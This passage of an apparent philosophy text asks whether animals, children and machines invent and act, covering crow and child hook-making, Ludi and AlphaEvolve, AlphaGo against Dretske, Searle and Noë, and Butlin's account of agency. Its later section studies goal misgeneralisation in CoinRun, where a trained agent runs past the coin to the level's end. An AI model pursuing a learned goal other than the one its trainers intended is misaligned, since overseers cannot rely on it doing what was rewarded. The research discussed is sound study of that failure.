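Sarah Beck and her colleagues gave Betty's problem to children, with a pipe cleaner for the wire and a sticker in the bucket. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make the hook (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011, *Making tools isn’t child’s play*). Very few children aged five or under succeeded, just over half did at eight, and 80 per cent did at ten (Cutting, 2024, *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?*). Across British studies, fewer than a tenth of children under five make a hook, and almost a third of 11-year-olds still fail (Rawlings, 2022, *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?*).

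The children's difficulty is thinking of the hook, not clumsiness. When an adult bends a pipe cleaner in front of them, even the youngest usually copy her and get the sticker. Most can also recognise a useful hook, since about 80 per cent of three- to seven-year-olds picked a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one. Winding pipe cleaners round a pen beforehand did not help, which suggests that the children already knew pipe cleaners bend.

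The comparison with Betty was unfair to the children, however, because she had used a hook before she had to make one. Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017), in *The effect of prior experience on children’s tool innovation*, gave some children the same advantage. The numbers who made a hook on their first attempt were:

| Age | After using a ready-made hook | Without using one |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
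| 6–7 | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Of the 28 children who never made a hook by themselves, 26 made one after an adult showed them how. So a single experience with a hook explains much of the younger children's success, and it may also explain much of Betty's.

Children retain what they learn this way but have trouble applying it to different materials. In a study Cutting describes, none of the four- and five-year-olds made a hook unaided at first. They then either saw a finished hook or watched an adult make one, and three months later 71 per cent made a hook. In another study, children who had just made a hook from a pipe cleaner could not make one out of wooden rods for the same tube.

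The hook task also counts only the invention the experimenters have in mind. Rawlings describes a study in the Republic of Congo in which children aged 4 to 12 received pipe cleaners two weeks before the test. Few made a hook for the bucket, but they had already made necklaces and bracelets with them.

### If acting required invention

A four-year-old who jabs at the bucket with a straight pipe cleaner wants the sticker and believes that jabbing might get it. She is acting intentionally, even if she never thinks of a hook. If acting required solving problems like this one, most four-year-olds and many adults would not act. Rawlings mentions a well-known puzzle in which people must fix a candle to a corkboard using only a matchbox and drawing pins. About three quarters of the American adults in one study failed it.

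Someone who thinks invention matters might require only a general capacity for it, which a child could show in her games and stories even if she fails with the bucket. This is more plausible, but it depends on whom the result must be new to. Cutting borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. Almost no child has ever had an idea that was new in history. Ideas that are new to the child are common, but a learning program also arrives at things that are new to it, as the simulated infants did when they learned what sound a given pressure would make. It is therefore hard to find a standard of novelty that includes the four-year-old and excludes every machine.

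Making something new may matter for autonomy even if acting doesn't require it. Hou could swim without inventing anything, but she depended less on her trainers once she could find her own way over a partition.

### Can anyone list the uses of a thing?

The computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argue that living things can find new uses for objects and that algorithms cannot. Their 2022 paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. Kauffman has often used the example of an engine block. It houses an engine's cylinders, but it can also serve as the rigid frame of a tractor, a paperweight or, because it has sharp corners, a tool for cracking coconuts.

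The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What an object is good for depends on what else is around and on what somebody wants, so its uses have no fixed number.
2. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper does not tell us that it opens coconuts.
3. Nobody can therefore write a complete list of uses in advance.
4. An algorithm can handle only possibilities that its programmer has defined in advance.
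5. So an algorithm cannot find truly new uses, and a machine that runs on algorithms cannot have general intelligence.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth confuses listing possibilities with having a way to produce them. Given enough time, a program can print every string of up to 200 letters and spaces, including "crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block", even though the programmer never thought of coconuts. Producing the suggestion is easy in principle, but it is difficult to find it among an astronomical number of useless strings and recognise that it would work.

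A machine can sometimes do the recognising by trying things out, as Ashby's homeostat did when he tied two of its magnets together. The homeostat needed only a way to vary its settings and a test of the result, not a list of everything that might happen to it.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can reply that Ashby's homeostat would never have begun to regulate anything except the position of its magnets, whereas an organism's needs make different things matter to it at different times. This is a stronger argument than the one about lists, but it is about where goals come from. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block has found a new use for the block, but their goal is to eat, as people have always wanted to do. Finding a new use therefore does not require a new goal, and a machine whose goal came from somebody else could still find a new use for something.

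### What programs have invented

In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested people and the language models of the time on problems such as how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. Most people associate the ruler with the compass, but the circle can be drawn by tracing the teapot's base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 95 per cent, while the models ranged from about 8 to 75 per cent.

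That comparison is now out of date, because much more capable models have replaced the ones in it. It also tested choosing rather than inventing, since the right answer was one of three options. Four-year-olds can choose a hook long before they can think of one themselves, so the models' failure to choose correctly did not show whether they could invent, and neither would success have.

Years earlier, a program called Ludi had invented something people wanted. Cameron Browne, then a doctoral student in Australia, wrote it to breed new board games by combining and altering the rules of existing ones. Ludi played the new games against itself and scored them on measures such as how often they ended in a draw and how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Of 1,389 new games, 19 scored as playable. The best known is Yavalath, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. A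 player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row without a fourth.

The two rules together can let a player force a win. A player who threatens to make four forces the opponent to block, and sometimes the blocking stone completes a row of three for the opponent, who then loses. People play Yavalath, and a publisher has sold it. The game counts against the philosopher Alva Noë's claim that computers make no new games, though Ludi had no use for a game and Browne had decided what would make one good.

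Programs have found new methods too. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Its language models proposed changes to programs, and the system kept the changes that did best on automatic tests. The method was new, which has not been established for Betty's hook, but people had chosen the problem and written the tests.

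Mathematical proofs are useful evidence because others can check them, and because the answer to a problem that has been open for years is unlikely to be in a program's training data. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. In January 2026 the language model GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can verify, solved number 728 on the standard list of them. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI systems had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He knew of no earlier proof, though people had proved similar results by similar methods.

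These cases, along with the animals and children, come out as follows:

| Case | New product | New method | New purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Hou | Yes, clearest in Malia, whose movements her trainers had never seen in any dolphin | Doubtful: avoiding what had already earned a fish may have been enough | Not in the sessions, where they worked for fish |
| Betty | Yes, a hook made of wire | Doubtful: wild crows bend their tools | No, she was after food |
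| Children who make the hook unaided | Yes, but new only to them | Yes, but new only to them | No, the experimenter set the task |
| Ludi | Yes, Yavalath | No, Browne wrote the search | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, a program | Yes, a faster way to multiply | No |
| GPT-5.2 and Aristotle | Yes, a proof | Doubtful: similar methods existed | No |

The last column is almost empty for the living things as well, partly because experimenters usually decide what counts as success. The living things do better outside the experiments. Hou leapt the partitions for company, though nobody had trained her to seek it that way, and the children in Congo decided for themselves to make jewellery from the pipe cleaners. Others had wanted company and jewellery before, but Hou and the children were pursuing their own purposes, whereas Ludi's purpose came from Browne, and it would have bred dull games if he had reversed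 its scores.

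## The Go program: playing or only computing

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in four of five games in Seoul. Most people would say that AlphaGo played Go better than Lee did. Some philosophers deny that a computer can play at all. In their view, a move has to mean something to whoever makes it, and AlphaGo's moves meant something only to people.

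### How AlphaGo selected its moves

A Go position typically allows about 250 moves, each with about as many replies, so no program can follow every possibility to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo handled this problem using neural networks, which are large formulas with numbers that training adjusts. A policy is a rule for selecting the next output from the present situation. AlphaGo's policy network received the board as a 19 × 19 image and gave each legal move a probability. It first learned to predict moves from records of games between strong human players, then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimated how likely each side was to win from a given position.

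These networks narrowed the search. The program tried a sequence of moves, starting with a promising move and a likely reply, and then estimated which side was ahead. It used this estimate to update its ratings of the moves that had led there. It repeated this many thousands of times, mostly on the moves that looked best so far, and then output the move it had tried most often. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur player, read the move off a screen and placed the stone.

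Placing the stones was not playing, although it was the only step spectators could see. Huang put down each stone intentionally, but he was not Lee's opponent because he did not choose where the stones went. A paralysed player who calls out her moves is playing, even though she never touches a stone. The policy network alone resembles a spectator who can guess a professional's next move, and the search alone resembles a commentator who tries out variations on a spare board. In the second game, AlphaGo chose a move that it estimated a human player would make about once in ten thousand times, so its prediction of human play did not determine the move by itself.

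If anything in the machine played Go, then, it was the whole system. The alternative is that DeepMind's programmers played Lee using AlphaGo.

### Meaning that comes from people

The American philosopher Fred Dretske would probably have credited the programmers with beating Lee. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguished what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. A carpenter drives in a nail with a hammer, and the hammer swings and strikes, but it does no carpentry. Dretske thought that computers don't even do arithmetic. They manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and a person uses the machine to add. None of the programmers could have beaten Lee unaided, but this is no objection, since a crane driver also lifts things he could never lift by hand.

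Dretske had given his reason in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). Applied to Go, it amounts to this argument:

1. What a system does when it manipulates symbols depends on what the symbols mean to that system, not just on what they mean to somebody else.
2. A computer's symbols have only the meaning that people give them, so they mean nothing to the computer.
3. Therefore a computer does not add or play Go, though people can use it for both.

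Philosophers call meaning of this kind derived. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a drinks machine with a device for recognising American quarters. Panama used to have a coin of the same size, weight and metal. If the device accepts the Panamanian coin in the United States, it makes a mistake. If somebody moves the machine to Panama, accepting that coin becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the device has changed. As with the torpedo and the noisemaker, whether the device has made a mistake depends on what its owners want.

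It is doubtful whether all of AlphaGo's symbols were like this. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, uses an ordinary line of programming to attack the claim that symbols mean nothing to a computer. A computer cannot work out "x + 1" without looking up what x stands for. If x stands for 6, the result is 7. Dietrich concludes that x has a meaning for the machine as well as for us, though he admits that it is a modest one, because x leads the machine to the numeral 6, whereas we take it to refer to the number. A cloakroom ticket leads to a coat in much the same way, so Dretske would hardly have seen this alone as a serious objection.

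Go, however, requires less meaning than most activities. A black stone refers to nothing outside the game. Its meaning lies in which stones it threatens, protects or connects, and AlphaGo could not have won without internal states that reflected those relations. The programmers decided how to encode a stone, but nobody assigned meanings to the values inside the networks. Those values came to reflect threats and connections because doing so improved the results during training.

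Dretske told Dennett that people could in principle build an artifact that acquired meanings of its own, but it would have to learn them rather than have them from the moment of its creation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state is still acquiring its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, and that nothing marks the change. This is a serious problem for animals, but a program can have such a line because engineers can stop its training on a particular day.

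Only one part of Dretske's argument survives, his requirement that symbols be relevant to the thing that manipulates them. A threatened group of stones was relevant to AlphaGo's choices because saving the group could raise the estimated chance of winning. But winning mattered only because the programmers had scored a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and had set up the training to increase that score.

Dennett thought that people are in a similar position. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot. For 400 years the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for the sleeper's sake. The biologist Richard Dawkins similarly described our bodies as machines for preserving our genes, yet our thoughts mean something to us. The comparison is imperfect, since genes have no purposes to pass on. But Dennett is right that the origin of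 an aim doesn't settle whose aim it is now. A girl whose father taught her Go because he wanted a champion in the family may come to want to win for herself.

### Whether a machine computes by itself

Dretske's argument allows that a computer manipulates symbols, even if they mean nothing to it. John Searle, who had objected to crediting thermostats with beliefs, came to doubt that a computer even has symbols. His best-known argument, from 1980, is that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a person could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. In March 1990 he added a separate argument about computation in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association.

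Searle argued that no physical process is a computation in itself, but only relative to someone who interprets it. His premises were that computing, on the standard definition, is the manipulation of symbols such as 0s and 1s, and that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. For example, 4 volts in a circuit is a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. He compared computing to being a chair. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them that way. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whatever anybody thinks about it.

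Searle was mainly attacking the theory that the brain is a computer, but his conclusion also applies to ordinary computers. When a person does long division, she consciously follows rules, and this explains what she writes down. According to Searle, a machine that gets the same answer is not literally following any rules. If so, AlphaGo did not even compute its moves, except from the point of view of the people who used it.

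The premise about symbols is the one to test, because it seems to let us interpret anything as anything. Searle accepted that the standard definition of computation has this consequence, and used the wall behind him as an example. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By that definition, the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

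But we could find the match only by listing what WordStar and the molecules each did during some minute and pairing the two lists afterwards. A program also determines what would have happened if the user had pressed a different key. In a computer, the keys are causally connected to the states that follow, but the wall has no keys, and the list of what its molecules did doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. A definition that requires the right causal connections, including those that are never used, therefore excludes the wall.

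Searle thought that a stricter definition could probably exclude it, but that somebody would still have to assign the symbols. A lamp with two switches, which lights only when both are on, can be used to check how much freedom this leaves:

| Switches | Lamp | If "on" and "lit" are 1 | If "on" and "lit" are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | unlit | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| off, on | unlit | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
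| on, off | unlit | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| on, on | lit | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

With the labels in the third column, the lamp computes "and", which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. With those in the last column, it computes "or", which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. So Searle is right that the causal structure does not determine a single answer, but it does limit the possible answers. Even if we choose the labels for each switch and for the lamp separately, we can get only eight of the 16 possible functions from two such inputs to one output, and never the one that gives 1 exactly when the inputs differ. This is because one combination of switch positions has a different result from the other three, whether or not anyone labels them.

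The remaining freedom to relabel matters little in Go. People can play it with buttons and bottle caps, and if a relabelling preserves which moves are legal, which ones capture and who wins, it describes the same game under other names. AlphaGo's users therefore could not simply decide what it computed.

How a device gets its results matters too. Dietrich compares two devices that give the product of 4 and 7. One adds four sevens, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. He argues that only the first device multiplies, because somebody must already have worked out the products in the table. People could use the table to multiply, but that doesn't mean the device multiplies, just as using a calculator as a doorstop doesn't make it a doorstop. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to store in any table, so AlphaGo had to work out its moves.

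However, a computation can be either an agent's action or just a process inside the agent. Lee did the computing himself when he counted up his territory, but his motor system did it when he picked up a stone. The reply to Searle establishes that a process inside AlphaGo worked out Go moves, but not that AlphaGo played.

### Struggling with the game

Alva Noë makes the more sweeping claim, in his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*, that computers do nothing at all and "don't even compute". He thinks that people who believe otherwise have too tame a picture of human activity. A game is a contest that exposes a player's weaknesses as well as a fixed set of rules and points, and a child at a chess tournament may feel sick with nerves. Learning the piano is a struggle because the hands have to do unnatural things. People in conversation keep questioning each other's words, which changes the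 language.

Go players have also argued over their rules. Black has an advantage from moving first, so White gets points in compensation, and Go organisations have repeatedly raised the number. AlphaGo could not ask whether the 7.5 points White got in Seoul were fair.

Noë does not set out his argument in steps, but Siddharth Muthukrishnan did so in a comment under Leiter Reports' *Computers plainly can’t think*, a post on a philosophy blog. In slightly simpler words, his reconstruction is:

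1. When people do something, they cannot separate doing it from reflecting on whether to do it and by what standards.
2. Computers do not reflect in this way.
3. Nothing can think, or do anything, unless it reflects in this way.
4. Therefore computers do not think or do anything.

Muthukrishnan rejects the claim that acting requires reflection, because it would exclude much of what people do. Someone absorbed in a mathematical problem is not asking whether it is a good problem, and a driver is not usually asking whether the rules of the road make sense, but both are plainly acting. Noë could answer that they are at least able to ask. Muthukrishnan points out that some machines would then qualify too, since a language model may respond to a badly worded problem with a question about what it means. AlphaGo would still not qualify, because it could output only moves, passes and resignations.

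Infants and animals would also fail a test that required reflection. An infant who kicks to shake a mobile cannot question whether it is worth shaking, and nobody supposes that a spider questions its reasons for crossing a web. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that a creature may have reasons for action without having the concepts that reflection would require. If she is right, a creature could act for reasons without being able to reflect on them. Reflection seems more like a condition for self-governed action, which the reluctant smoker falls short of, than a condition for acting at all.

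A defender of Noë in the same Leiter Reports discussion read him differently, as saying mainly that playing is difficult for us. On this reading, we struggle because we want to succeed, and a machine can no more want to win at chess than it can want to eat. Animals and infants meet this standard much better. Betty the crow wanted the food in the bucket and had trouble getting it, and some infants cry when a toy stops responding to them. But struggle cannot be necessary either, because a champion who beats a beginner without effort or nerves is still playing.

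Noë's remaining point is about wanting. He writes that computers "don't have concerns of their own", and this is his strongest premise because it doesn't depend on reflection or nausea. He supports it with an idea from Hans Jonas, who held that having a world at all begins with irritability, a living thing's sensitivity to disturbance. The argument against AlphaGo then rests on what it takes to have concerns rather than what it takes to play a game.

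### When imitating an activity is performing it

Functionalists believe that what a state or activity is depends on its causes, its effects and its connections with other states, not on whether the thing that has it is made of cells or silicon. By this standard, there is a good case that AlphaGo played Go. It answered Lee's moves, compared its options by how likely they were to win, and resigned the fourth game when its estimated chance of winning fell too low. We would look for much the same things to decide whether a person at a board was playing Go or just making patterns with the stones.

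An earlier dispute about chess shows the strength and limits of this reply. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) describes how Seymour Papert, a mathematician and computer scientist, arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the program beat Dreyfus badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert thought it was a mistake to treat whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question when some computers could play it to some degree. He also warned against relying on introspection, because how chess feels to us doesn't tell us how a machine must work to get the same result, and it tells us little about how our own brains work.

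This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines cannot produce strong moves, but a weaker one to Noë, who can accept all of AlphaGo's wins. Papert himself separated how well a machine could play from whether its inner experience would resemble ours, and declined to discuss the second question.

Strong moves would not settle whether AlphaGo was playing Go or only computing, since matching movements can have different causes, as Buster's fall and the woman's did. A functionalist can agree, because an activity's role includes its inner causes. A cat that happened to knock stones onto winning points would not be playing Go, because nothing in the cat would connect the stones with winning, whereas something in AlphaGo did connect them.

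Critics reply that AlphaGo only simulated playing. They point out that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, and Searle adds that nobody thinks a weather program explains how a hurricane works. But a program that imitates, step by step, a clerk adding up a column of figures arrives at the same total, and the clerk's employer can use that total just as well. The weather program produces no storm because it moves no air or water, which is what a storm consists of. Adding is a matter of getting from some numbers to their sum, which the imitation also does.

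Imitating an activity is therefore performing it when the imitation reproduces everything the activity requires. Searle's own example of a word processor that simulates a typewriter fits this rule. He was right that the program does not explain how typewriters work, but he did use it to write his address.

If playing Go only means making legal moves until the game is won or lost, a program that computes the moves is really playing, just as a program that computes a sum is really adding. On this view, the four games Lee lost to AlphaGo were real, not simulated. If playing also requires trying to win, whether AlphaGo played depends on what trying is. A functionalist will say that trying is having the right connections between an aim, some estimates and the resulting moves, all of which AlphaGo had. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that some systems that plan ahead can act for reasons.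 Noë would say that trying depends on caring about the result, and that imitating the effects of caring doesn't make a program care, just as simulating rain doesn't make it rain inside a weather model.

The match offers some support for Noë. Lee said he retired in 2019 because the rise of AI meant he could never be the best player. Losing the fourth game threatened nothing AlphaGo needed, and its engineers could have copied the program onto other hardware if the first computers had failed. Still, a grandfather who plays draughts with a child is certainly playing, even if he doesn't mind losing. Noë can answer that the grandfather still cares about something, such as pleasing the child, and that AlphaGo did not.

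## The trained agent that learned the wrong goal

AlphaGo's programmers wanted it to win, and training produced a program that did, but training does not always produce what programmers want. In 2021, researchers rewarded a program for reaching the coin in a simple video game, and it learned to run to the end of the level, even when that meant passing the coin. Nobody had wanted it to do this, so its goal, if it had one, did not simply come from its makers as the torpedo's did. The case is relevant to some philosophers' view that a system can act only if it has learned its goals from the effects of its own behaviour.

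### How reward changes a program

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a description of its situation, produces an output and then gets a number called the reward. It isn't given the correct output. A training procedure adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing outputs, so that it collects more reward in total. Researchers call any such program an agent, but that doesn't settle whether it acts in the sense that a spider does.

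Many useful outputs earn nothing at the time. Jumping over a pit brings no reward until the character reaches the coin much later, and the training procedure has to give the jump some of the credit. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow each output in each situation. After every step it computes

error = *r* + *γV* − *Q*.

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the estimate for the best output in the new situation, and *Q* is the estimate for the output just made. The number *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The procedure then changes *Q* by a fraction of the error.

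Suppose a character starts two steps from a coin worth 10, *γ* is 0.9, and each estimate begins at 0 and changes by half its error:

| After | Estimate for the first step | Estimate for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Run 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Run 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many runs | 9 | 10 |

The first run changes only the estimate for the step that reached the coin. On the second run, the step before it leads to a situation that now has some value, so that step's estimate rises too, although it has never earned a reward itself. With enough runs, the estimates rise for every step back to the start of the level.

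The program that ran past the coin learned by a related method. One part of its neural network, the critic, estimated how much reward lay ahead, and another, the actor, was the policy. Training made an output more likely when it led to more reward than the critic had estimated.

### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well programs play levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

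Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on 100,000 levels of a video game for 200 million steps. The program earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The program still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

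They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a program keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. The program was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the reward was not the problem. But a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have come at the same moment on every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could favour one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn.

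A character that keeps running right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The trained program got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, and a crude program that moved and jumped rightward at random got it 55.50 per cent. The trained program's small lead may come from avoiding monsters. On one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their program instead with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their program missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

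More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to collect coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a proprietary method that compared the old levels with the new ones and produced two candidate goals. A person then picked the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training, the program got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time, or 65.42 per cent in a version that pursued both goals without the person's help. They stress that the program received no reward on the new levels, but the person's choice determined which goal it pursued, and the original training levels had not shown which goal was right.

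### Which goal it had learned

Moving right and reaching the end wall also go together on ordinary levels. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that the policy's goal was moving right. But the critic, another part of the same program, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

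With CoinRun, the researchers could rule out possible goals by changing the program's surroundings. This is some progress on the torpedo, whose goal we could settle only by asking what the German navy wanted. But if the actor and the critic favour different things, "the program's goal" may not refer to any single thing inside it.

The CoinRun program may also have had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish programs that pursue the wrong goal from programs that merely fail, so they used a test devised by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues. The test compares how probable a path would be if the program were heading for a particular place with how probable it would be if the program were following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, paths to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming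 from a goal-seeker. The probability was 0.07 for paths made by moving at random until meeting a memorised route. The researchers had generated these paths by set procedures, so the result shows that the test can tell such paths apart, but not that the CoinRun program would pass it.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to calling a trained policy an "agent" before anyone knows how it works. The post compares this to a detective picking a suspect at random and calling them a criminal. The word would be appropriate if a policy turned out to search several moves ahead for something it represented internally. Langosco and colleagues did not claim that their policy did this.

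### What triggers a movement and what shaped it

The program's internal activity explains only part of why the character jumps. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever made that kind of event produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but only because of the hardware and programming, which are structuring causes. In CoinRun, a picture of a pit triggers a jump, and the structuring cause is the training, in which jumping at such pictures led to more reward than running on.

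For Dretske, an action needs a particular sort of structuring cause. Suppose a bird is learning to eat red pellets. When it sees one, its visual system enters a certain state. Pecking then gets the bird something tasty, so a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are in view, so what the state indicates helps explain why the bird now pecks. A thermostat also has a state that occurs when it's cold and turns on the heating, but somebody built in that connection, so the thermostat didn't learn it.

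Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer can set up the same connection. One answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, grants Dretske the requirement but finds this answer unsatisfying. It relies on our reluctance to call thermostats agents without justifying that reluctance.

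### Learning from examples and learning from results

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, or learning to match examples. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and the training procedure then adjusted it toward the correct label. AlexNet has an internal pattern that occurs when it is shown pandas, and training made that pattern cause the output "panda" because it occurs with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions even though it isn't pursuing anything.

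AlexNet's label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never have learned to mislabel one picture to get an easier one. In CoinRun, each output changes what the program receives next, and the reward depends on a series of outputs. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how much an output contributes to later success.

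Butlin describes a minimal kind of agency, much simpler than that of a person who plans and reflects. A program that finds its way with a map its programmer supplied still doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. Neither does a language model that has learned only to predict the next word.

Butlin's account of agency depends heavily on a system's history. Suppose somebody records what the trained CoinRun program outputs in each situation and uses the records as examples to train a second program. The two may play identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its training depended on the results of its outputs. Buster's fall differed from the woman's because he was controlling his body at the time, whereas the two programs might differ only in their histories. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence, and thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human that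 formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

Butlin holds that a system's goal is what learning selected its outputs for, which in reinforcement learning is reward. Only the coin brought reward, so on this view the program failed at its own goal when it ran past the coin, much as *E. coli* does when it swims toward a chemical it can't use. Langosco and colleagues instead infer the goal from the program's behaviour, so on their view it succeeded at something its trainers didn't want. Their answer is more useful for predicting what the program will do next.

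### Searching ahead and having reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further for systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead, arguing that they are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he describes in the earlier paper, is one example. As it explores, it fills in one table of where each output leads and another of how much reward each situation brings. It then adds up the reward it expects from every series of outputs up to a fixed length, and begins the series with the highest total. The CoinRun program had no such tables and went straight from picture to output.

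*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats something like this as essential to agency, which it defines as the ability to model what would result from one's possible actions. R-Max would plausibly qualify as an agent, and the CoinRun program probably would not.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and we can find them in its programming and surroundings. But acting for a reason requires more than having behaviour that can be explained. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping explains her absence, but it wasn't her reason for staying away. If she sees a doctor because she keeps oversleeping, it is her reason for going. Sandis asks whether robots can act on considerations that they take to favour what they are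 doing.

Dretske's triggering and structuring causes only give reasons why an agent acts. Searching ahead comes closer to giving a reason for which the agent acts, because a predicted result helps select the output. If the table showed a smaller reward at the end of one route, R-Max might choose another. Whether this is enough depends on what it means to take something to favour an action. R-Max does this in a small way if all it requires is that a prediction helps select the action in this way. But if it also requires some grasp of why the result is worth having, R-Max doesn't do it, because it only maximises a number.

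### Changing what an output does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Researchers could test for this by experiment. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. When it steps to one side, it ends up there with probability *p*, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability

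*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

and stepping left gets it with the remaining probability. Changing *p* and *q* changes the better choice:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it steps right | If it steps left | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A real mouse would probably switch sides when the better step did, if it had enough trials to learn about each change. A clockwork mouse that always steps right would look just as clever in the first and last rows but fail in the other two.

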